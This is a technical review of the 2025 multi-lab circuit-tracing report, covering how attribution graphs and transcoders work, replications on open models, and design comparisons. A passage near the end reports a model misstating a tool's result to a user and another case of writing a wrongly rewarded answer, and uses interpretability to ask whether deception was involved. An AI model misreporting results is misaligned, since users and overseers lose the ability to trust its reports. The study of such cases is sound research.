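# The Circuits Research Landscape: the August 2025 multi-lab report on circuit tracing

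## How attribution graphs are built, and who wrote the report

*The Circuits Research Landscape: Results and Perspectives* reports on a method for working out how a language model arrives at a particular output. Lindsey, Ameisen and sixteen colleagues published it in August 2025 on Neuronpedia, a website where people can inspect the internals of language models. They came from five organisations: the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire AI, the open-source research group EleutherAI, and Decode, which runs Neuronpedia. Lin (2025) announced the report on 6 August in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

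*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs in March 2025. Each graph is a diagram of the internal steps that lead from the input words of one prompt to the output. Two Anthropic research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed open-source code for the method, which Anthropic released at the end of May. The August 2025 report gathers what several groups found using their own implementations on open models.

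The report is more a replication by collaborators than an outside audit. Four of its eighteen authors (Lindsey, Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Callum McDougall) also wrote the March 2025 paper, and according to Lin, Anthropic spent significant time helping other groups implement the work properly. That help makes implementation errors less likely, but it also means the groups shared advice and probably some assumptions.

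Lindsey and colleagues wanted to replicate and extend the March results and to place the method among other ways of studying models. They compare this research to biology. A language model's mechanisms emerge in training rather than being designed by hand, so understanding them is more like natural science than engineering. The practical aims are to predict unexpected behaviour in deployment and to repair known faults. Researchers use attribution graphs to find hypotheses that nobody would have guessed, whereas some other methods test hypotheses they already have. A finished graph is a hypothesis about a circuit, which a researcher still has to test by intervening on the model and observing what changes.

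They also make the bolder claim that the field's existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions about models, and that researchers should spend more of their effort using them. Their main evidence is a set of case studies in which Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a frontier model at the time, and found mechanisms behind behaviours such as multi-step reasoning and planning. Those cases are good evidence that the method can work, but they provide much less evidence about how often it does.

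### From neurons to transcoders

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a representation of that token alone. The stream passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts that read from the stream and add their results back to it: attention, which moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

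The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret, though they are the obvious units to study. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *circuit-tracer*. A single neuron fires for many unrelated concepts, probably because the model has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Neurons are also non-zero so often that it is difficult to tell when one is really active.

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP with a much wider layer in which almost all units, called features, are zero at any one time. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and train the transcoder to predict the MLP's output from its input, while penalising or capping the number of active features. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features for each layer of the Qwen-3 models. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages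 that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. The labels can be wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5.

In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), features write only to the output of their own layer. The March 2025 paper used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the stream at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. This helps because models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and a PLT needs a separate feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the PLT graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is much easier to read, but the original model may actually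 take seven steps, and this concern later led to a dispute over cross-layer designs.

Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream that the CLT reads at layer $\ell$, and $y^{\ell}$ for the output of the MLP there. The CLT first computes its feature activations:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ has one row per feature, and JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it clears a threshold learned in training. To reconstruct the MLP output at layer $\ell$, the CLT adds up what the features of that layer and of every earlier layer write there:

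$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end. For positive inputs, the tanh function rises from 0 and flattens out at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features and depends little on how strongly each one fires. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking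 every activation and enlarging the decoder to compensate, without making the features any sparser.

The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the corresponding figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

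### Replacement models and exact edges

Swapping all of a model's MLPs for a transcoder gives the replacement model. When it runs on its own, it drifts from the original because a small error at an early layer changes the input to every later one. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to filter out uninteresting cases, so this is not a rate for ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, omits this restriction and gives the figure as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection.

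The replacement model disagrees with the original too often to explain it reliably, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position), the denominators the normalisation steps use to rescale the stream, and the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They hold the patterns and denominators fixed and add the gaps back as constants. The resulting model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that one prompt.

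The match is built in, so it doesn't show whether the two models take the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. They call agreement in the steps "mechanistic faithfulness" and test it by perturbing both models and comparing the responses.

Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the edges of the graph exact. Consider what lies between the output of one feature and the input of a later one. The signal can travel straight along the residual stream, which only adds. It can pass through attention, where the nonlinear part is the calculation of the pattern; with the pattern fixed, attention just multiplies the signal by constant matrices. Normalisation divides by a number, which is nonlinear only so long as the number depends on the signal. The MLPs drop out, because features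 have taken their place. That leaves addition and multiplication by constants, and the direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is a plain product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the linear routes from source to target. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds exactly 2 to the target's input. The target's whole input, before it meets the threshold, is the sum of the edges that arrive there. For a CLT feature the weight collects contributions from every layer that the source writes to before the target reads:

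$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source sits at token position $c_s$ and layer $\ell_s$, the target at $c_t$ and $\ell_t$, and $J$ is the matrix describing how the frozen model carries a signal from source to target. One backward pass from a target yields all of its incoming edges. Earlier methods either switched features off one at a time, with a separate run of the model for each, or used gradient estimates that Hanna and colleagues describe as faster but of lower quality. The new procedure takes little compute by comparison. Hanna and Ameisen needed seconds per graph for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. The tradeoff for this exactness is that a graph contains the information attention moved, but not the reason it was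 moved.

### Pruning and the replacement score

A graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the candidate output tokens, and the error nodes. An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder did not reconstruct. It has no inputs and no interpretation, so a researcher can't trace a path back past it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to remove the ones that matter least. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $\hat{A}$. Multiplying edges along a path gives the strength of that path, and summing over paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

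$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of 500. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236. Because the method takes absolute values, an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that excites it.

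The same matrix gives the replacement score, which the August 2025 report uses to compare transcoders. Every path that ends at the output begins at either an input token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of influence that begins at tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition. For example, suppose a graph has a single feature, F. The output takes 0.7 of its input from F and 0.3 from an error node, while F takes 0.8 of its input from a token and 0.2 from another error node. The token's influence on the output is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the error nodes' influence is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the replacement score is 0.56.

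Researchers often report a completeness score alongside the replacement score. It gives partial credit by averaging the error-free share of each node's direct input, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the example, the output has a share of 0.7 and a weight of 1, and F has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 0.7, so completeness is (0.7 + 0.56) / 1.7, or about 0.74. Completeness is higher here because the replacement score gives no credit for a path that starts from an error, even if features explain the rest of the path.

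*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, meaning how closely transcoders approximate the MLPs' outputs. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how well the whole replacement model stands in for the original. That requires comparing the two models' predictions, and the 50% figure comes from such a comparison. Researchers compute the replacement score with the error nodes still present, so mistakes don't accumulate from layer to layer. For pruned graphs, Lindsey and colleagues add each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, so heavy pruning lowers the score.

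### Supernodes and steering

A pruned graph can still hold hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into a supernode, a group that a researcher treats as one node. They group features by hand, which is partly a matter of judgement, because they found no automatic method that covered every case they needed.

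The last step is steering, which means setting features to chosen values and rerunning the model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In Lin's example, the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the graph suggests a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the "Texas" supernode made the model answer Albany, the capital of a different state. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made it answer Texas. Lin calls such results strong evidence for the hypothesis, though not proof.

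The strength of this evidence depends on which part of the chain the experiment tests. Suppose that in the graph feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the output. With attention frozen, suppressing A will suppress B almost automatically, because the edge between them is a linear effect of the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative test is whether C and the output also change. They also tested their own case studies fairly leniently. They usually perturbed whole supernodes, often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little, and typically reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

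In a broader check on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph (set it to zero) and compared the effect on each later feature with the influence that the graph assigned to that pair. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. They tested effects on the model's output separately, and found that a feature's total influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than either its direct edge to the output or its activation did.

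The strictest check applied the same disturbances to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for showing what a feature does a layer or two downstream than for tracing a chain through the full depth of the model.

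## What the groups found in open models

By August 2025, three groups had working code for attribution graphs on open models. According to Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracer library, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. The library first supported Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B (2B means two billion parameters), and later Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes call the Llama model "Llama 3.1 1B". EleutherAI wrote a separate library, Attribute, and Neuronpedia hosts a graph that EleutherAI made for Gelu-4L, a four-layer model. Goodfire wrote code for internal use and applied it to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019.

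Lindsey and colleagues report that these replications reproduced many of the March findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. The report gives examples but no success rate. Goodfire's example is more independent than the Gemma results, which come from the method's original developers and the fellows they mentored. Goodfire wrote its own implementation of the algorithm and tried it on a task that other researchers had already explained by different means.

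### From Dallas to Austin in Gemma-2 2B

One of the best-known March findings was that Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. A model could also reach Austin in one step if it had learned to associate the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Gemma-2 2B, which they describe as a relatively weak model. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", "Texas" features became active and fed into "say Austin" features, but the graph also had paths straight from Dallas to Austin.

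Hanna and colleagues tested the Texas step by swapping in another state. They built a graph for the Dallas prompt with a CLT of 2.5 million features and labelled the Texas features by hand. They did the same for a prompt about Oakland to get California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the position of the word "Dallas", and set the California features to 10 times their original value. They restricted the intervention to layers 16–21, which were late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

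Before the intervention, the model gave Austin a probability of 0.441, and Sacramento was not among its top five tokens. Afterwards, Sacramento ranked first at 0.303, and Austin had fallen to 0.087. "San" ranked second at 0.112, and was probably the start of a Californian city's name, such as San Francisco.

This is hard to explain if Gemma only associates Dallas with Austin, because changing the state then shouldn't produce the new state's capital in particular. The "San" result suggests that the California features promote Californian places in general, but Sacramento was almost three times as likely as "San", so something in the model was still promoting capitals.

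The experiment doesn't show how much the model's ordinary answer depends on the Texas features. Multiplying features by −4 and 10 pushes them far outside their normal range on this prompt, which could overwhelm the shortcut however much it normally contributes. A better test would be to set the Texas features to zero, leave the California features unchanged, and measure how much of Austin's probability remains.

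Hanna and colleagues also reproduced a March finding about languages. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), Gemma continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph had separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout the generation, the model wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The output switched to English but was still about basketball, as expected from the graph, although this was one sampled continuation of one prompt.

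### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

Goodfire's study is a more demanding test because its results could be compared with an existing answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the model's total probability for valid years was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than for invalid ones.

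To find the components responsible, the researchers took activations from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, fed them to one component at a time, and recorded how much the difference shrank. A few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 turn it into a preference for later years. The MLPs of layers 9 and 10 boost exactly the years above the start year. When the researchers gave the 01 sentence to everything outside this circuit, 89.5% of the original difference remained. When they gave it to the circuit instead, the difference fell to −36.6 points, meaning the model favoured invalid years.

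Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with 589,824 features, or 49,152 for each of the 12 layers. It had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, presumably the rate at which the replacement model's top token matched that of GPT-2. The researchers drew their graph from just one sentence of the same type, about a war that began in 1711. For each of the ten likeliest outputs they took the 16 features with the strongest edges to it. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and calculated how strongly each feature promoted each possible end year $t$:

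$$\text{logit-attr}(f,t) = \Big\langle a_f \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} W_{dec,f}^{\ell \to \ell'},\; W^{U}_{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum adds up everything that feature $f$, at layer $\ell$, writes to its own and later layers. $W^U_t$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token $t$. The result for each feature is a heatmap with start years on one axis and end years on the other. The researchers compared the heatmaps with each feature's most strongly activating passages and picked out the features with the clearest or most interesting interpretations, including these:

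| Feature | Start years where it acts | End years it promotes | Text that activates it most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, especially above 60 | Larger years in passages full of dates |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 | Just before larger numbers |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 | Just before numbers under 30 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers | Between opposites, as in "pros and cons" |
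| 402486 | Under 27 | Small numbers | Just before numbers under 31 |

The graph was broadly correct. Many features ran from the token "11" to the final position and were most concentrated in the later layers, and the most influential ones did promote larger numbers. Goodfire got this result without the laborious interventions of the 2023 study.

The individual features look much less like a greater-than operation. Feature 425104, the strongest contributor to the output "18", promotes large numbers almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year ends in 90. Feature 349410 acts for only one start year, more like an entry in a table than a comparison. The parity feature, 399423, ranked sixth of 146 for the output "20", although whether a number is even has nothing to do with whether it is larger. Goodfire interprets this feature as a general representation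 of opposites, but one heatmap and a list of passages are weak evidence for that. Feature 402486 promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, which works against the correct answer, yet it ranked 14th of 137. It may detect contexts where small numbers are common, with other features outweighing it here.

Some of this difference from the 2023 circuit probably comes from the method rather than GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues think the features are likely narrow because transcoders are trained to be sparse. Selecting features on one prompt makes the problem worse, because a graph for 1711 will include any feature specific to 11. Goodfire suspects that many similar features exist for other years, and that combining scores over several prompts might remove the distractors and leave something closer to the 2023 circuit.

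Goodfire also cautions that for some features, the heatmap and the activating passages suggest different interpretations. In the passages, feature 425104 seems to depend on the earlier dates, but in the heatmap it mostly ignores the start year. Feature 349410 responds only to 11 in the heatmap, but to a range of numbers in the passages. Goodfire doesn't know why they disagree. Each heatmap covers one feature in isolation, and the technique behind it was designed for ordinary transformer components, which write one vector each, whereas a CLT feature writes several. Steering would help settle which interpretation is right, but the study relied on heatmaps and passages.

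### Clauses, letters and rhymes

Another example is grammatical ambiguity. In "Because the suspect changed the file", "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause, as in "Because the suspect changed, the file was discarded" without the comma. Lindsey and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 1B has features for "this token ends a clause" and "this token is a sentence's subject", and that intervening on them changes how the model continues.

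They credit the finding to *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024), which studied Pythia-70m and Gemma-2 2B with sparse autoencoders. These resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input. In Pythia, Hanna and Mueller found features for the ends of subordinate clauses, for subjects and for objects, alongside some heuristics unrelated to syntax. Features for both readings of a sentence were active at once, so the model seemed to keep both open. Finding similar features in Llama with transcoders is therefore evidence that they don't depend on one model or one kind of sparse network. This holds even if neither study found the whole mechanism. Hanna and Mueller say they did not, and their two Pythia circuits scored 0.20 and 3.48 on a faithfulness measure where 1 is ideal.

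The groups also found features for the spelling of single tokens, such as "begins with the letter A" or "contains the letter i". These appear especially when spelling or sound matters, as in acronyms and rhymes. They often fit the task imperfectly. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine dedicated "-ent" features with features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". Lindsey and colleagues are unsure how to interpret this. The model may reach its rhyme through a "consensus of heuristics", in which several rough rules add up to a good answer. Or it may have a single representation of the rhyme that the transcoder has divided among several features, a known problem called feature splitting.

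Later work on Qwen-3 offers some support for the idea that models build rhymes from parts. Hanna and Ameisen found that these models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and that steering those features can change the rhyme. But these features also came from transcoders, which could have split a single representation in the same way, so the question remains open.

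### Larger models

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the behaviours and mechanisms found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but said work on larger models was under way. By November 2025, Hanna and colleagues had extended circuit-tracer to models of 14 billion parameters, up from a maximum of 2 billion in earlier open-source work. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) presents a library meant to make CLT training scale.

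Hanna and Ameisen used the larger models to study planning. In one of the March findings, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", activated a "rabbit" feature before writing the next line, and then wrote a line that led up to the word. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for this kind of planning. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a context that fits the word (backward planning). Predicting the later word from the model's activations is not enough, since the model may not be using that information.

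They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. The dataset had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and 105 of them called for "an". Every model was good at producing "a", the more common article. Only the 14B model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a".

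The graphs contained features for the planned word, which fed features that promote the right article. Setting the planning features to zero made successful models worse on "an" examples, and multiplying them by five greatly improved the models that had failed. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Boosting the planning features also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so these models seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism too.

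A similar task with "is" and "are" gave similar results. The small models could subtract correctly and still write "there are 1 dog", so their problem wasn't a failure to work out the answer. A Spanish version with "el" and "la" largely failed. Even the best model recognised fewer than about 60% of the "la" cases, and the interventions had little effect, mainly because few planning features were active.

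Rhyming couplets required planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 opening lines and had each model write the second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its graphs showed features that detect the approaching end of a line and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where the rhyme features are active. To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed those rhyme features and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly strong effect, since they missed a third or more of rhymes even without the intervention.

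To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the words written under steering made the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word of both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model succeeded about equally often with both lines, so the steered line had not made the rhyme easier to reach. The larger models showed some planning over short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

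These results fit the impression that small models have less interesting mechanisms, and they show that some mechanisms develop as models get larger. They can't show that size alone explains the gap with Claude, because all five models belong to one family and Anthropic trained Claude differently.

Anthropic has meanwhile applied attribution graphs to a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's February report on its safety tests, describes two cases. The graphs used weakly causal crosscoders, another kind of sparse network that spans layers, instead of CLTs.

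In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem, but Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so researchers wanted to know whether the model had intended to mislead. The graph showed two competing routes to the output. One ran from the tool's result through an "ends in 92" feature. The other ran from an "ends in 91" feature that was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool, and this second route determined the output. Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from an answer the model had already computed, not from an intention to deceive. But deception features activated after the model gave the number, and other methods also suggested that it then represented its statement as misleading, so the graph explained where the number came from but only partly answered the question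 of the model's honesty.

In the other case, which arose during training, Claude repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but then wrote 48, with increasing signs of distress. Training had mistakenly rewarded 48. In the graph, the output traced back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while Claude read the problem, which suggests that Claude had memorised the wrong answer. An activation oracle, a version of Claude that Anthropic trained to describe internal activations in words, supported this reading by describing 48 as "the standard answer".

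Both explanations are plausible and address questions researchers had about a model they were preparing to release, but Anthropic doesn't describe steering the features in either graph. In the tool case, a direct test would have been to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether Claude then reported 492.

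## Which transcoder to train, and the dispute over cross-layer designs

Every graph in the previous section depended on the transcoder used, and different designs can give different accounts of the same behaviour. The March 2025 paper relied on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which take a lot of compute to train. "The Circuits Research Landscape" compared them with designs that need less compute and found that CLTs still had the best replacement scores. Later work has raised doubts about whether a higher score means a more accurate account of the model.

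### The comparison on GPT-2

Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders of several designs on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens of text. They built unpruned graphs for 260 prompts and plotted the replacement score (the share of influence on the output that begins at input tokens) against L0, the average number of active features per token.

They also kept the number of parameters roughly equal. For GPT-2's 12 layers, a set of PLTs needs 12 encoder matrices and 12 decoder matrices. A CLT also has 12 encoders, but its layer-1 features need 12 decoders, its layer-2 features need 11, and so on, for a total of 78 decoders and 90 matrices. The CLTs had $2^{15}$ (32,768) features per layer and the PLTs had $2^{17}$ (131,072). Each PLT matrix was four times as wide, so the 24 PLT matrices had as many parameters as 96 CLT matrices, close to the CLT's 90.

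CLTs generally scored higher, even though the PLTs had slightly more parameters and four times as many features. The difference was not dramatic. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports an even smaller gap on an image model, where CLTs matched or slightly outperformed PLTs as substitutes for the model's MLPs. Both did badly when they replaced every layer for all tokens. That experiment measured the model's accuracy after the replacement, not the quality of its graphs.

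The groups also varied the activation function, the step that determines which features are active. Besides JumpReLU, they tried ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the K largest values. All three worked reasonably well, and JumpReLU gave the best CLTs. But JumpReLU and ReLU control sparsity only through a penalty, whose strength interacts with the learning rate and other settings. Poor settings leave many features dead, meaning they never activate. TopK lets researchers choose L0 directly, though it can also produce many dead features.

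In their main TopK runs, Lindsey and colleagues kept the same number of features in every layer. They had also begun testing a version that picks the strongest features across all layers at once. Zhuo and colleagues developed this idea in November 2026 and compared it with the alternatives on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model:

| CLT activation function | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score |
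| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |

BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across all the tokens in a training batch. It did slightly better than the others during training, but it needs fixed thresholds at inference, and these were too high.

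JumpReLU does much worse in Zhuo and colleagues' results than in the August comparison, but they trained it with a different sparsity penalty, it missed its target of 360 active features, and 41% of its features were dead. This is good evidence that JumpReLU is hard to train well, but weaker evidence about how it performs when carefully tuned.

### Cheaper substitutes for cross-layer features

One candidate was the skip transcoder, which adds a linear shortcut from the MLP's input to its output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, defined it as

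$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The matrix $W_{skip}$ captures the roughly linear part of the MLP, so the sparse features only have to represent the rest. Paulo and colleagues found that adding the matrix lowered reconstruction error without making features less interpretable. They expected it to help with circuits too, but hadn't tested that.

There was good reason to hope so, because when a feature writes to the residual stream, the shortcuts in later layers pass its signal into later MLP outputs. This gives the feature something like the extra decoders of a CLT, without the need to train them.

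On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but generally had worse replacement scores, except when very few features were active. Lindsey and colleagues think the skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers as well as useful signals. Reconstruction error doesn't reflect this, because it only measures how closely the transcoder's output matches the MLP's. But if 30% of what a skip connection reads comes from earlier error nodes, 30% of its contribution in the graph traces back to error. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections had the same two effects, but reconstruction improved enough that skip PLTs did better overall than ordinary ones, though still worse than CLTs.

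The other main candidate was the incremental CLT, which saves memory by sharing decoders. In an ordinary CLT, every pair of source and target layers has its own decoder matrix. An incremental CLT has only one for each target layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}$$

For GPT-2 this means 12 decoders instead of 78, so the groups could use three times as many features per layer. The sum can also be carried forward from one layer to the next, which keeps computation close to that of a PLT. However, features with the same index in different layers must all write the same vector to a given target layer.

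Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs of the same size. With a skip connection added, they did about as well as ordinary CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating this result and didn't explain why a skip connection would help incremental CLTs when it hadn't helped PLTs on the same model.

### Finetuning and pruning

Transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each MLP's output, which is only indirectly related to what the whole model predicts. The groups therefore tried finetuning a skip PLT on GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions as well. They ran the replacement model without error nodes and measured its KL divergence from the original, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. Finetuning reduced the divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 and barely changed the unexplained variance (0.226 to 0.23), but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to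 0.705.

So a replacement model can make better predictions and still produce slightly worse graphs. This result comes from one attempt on one design, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a different balance between the two objectives might have worked. Draye and colleagues later tried optimising the replacement score directly, but found the results unstable and noisy.

Researchers also have to decide how sparse the transcoder should be. They can get a small graph either by training a very sparse transcoder or by training a denser one and pruning its graphs. Tests with ReLU CLTs showed that combining the two works best. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with roughly 5–10 times as many active features as the final graph should have. For a graph with about 10 features per token, that means an L0 of 50 to 100 before pruning. This probably works better because pruning is based on how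 much each feature matters for a particular output, whereas the training penalty applies to every active feature regardless of its effect on that output.

### What training costs

Storage is one obstacle. According to Lindsey and colleagues, saving a one-billion-parameter Llama model's activations for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. The model has 16 layers, each with an input and an output of 2,048 numbers, so at two bytes per number each token takes 131,072 bytes. Most groups therefore keep a smaller buffer of activations and refill it as they train.

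Researchers usually shuffle the tokens so that each batch draws on many texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping this step made performance significantly worse, whereas the August groups found that it made training less stable but hardly affected the final result.

Memory is the larger problem for CLTs, because the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, which is 78 for GPT-2 Small, 136 for Llama 3.2 1B and 666 for Qwen3-8B. The optimiser's running statistics for each parameter take up even more memory than the parameters themselves. PLTs are easier to fit on a small machine because researchers can train a few layers at a time.

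Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimated 3,844 hours. They still judged CLTs at least as efficient as PLTs, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach the same performance.

Later libraries have reduced the storage and computation needed to train CLTs. Draye and colleagues' CLT-Forge compresses stored activations, which cut the storage for a run of 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to 4 but introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error. The library also divides the features among several chips and, once few enough features are active, computes the outputs of only those features. With these changes, they trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in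 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 for their CLTs. Zhuo and colleagues used a similar method of skipping inactive features on Qwen3-8B, which made each training step 2.9 times faster. It was simpler to implement with TopK, which fixes the number of active features.

### Shorter paths and skipped steps

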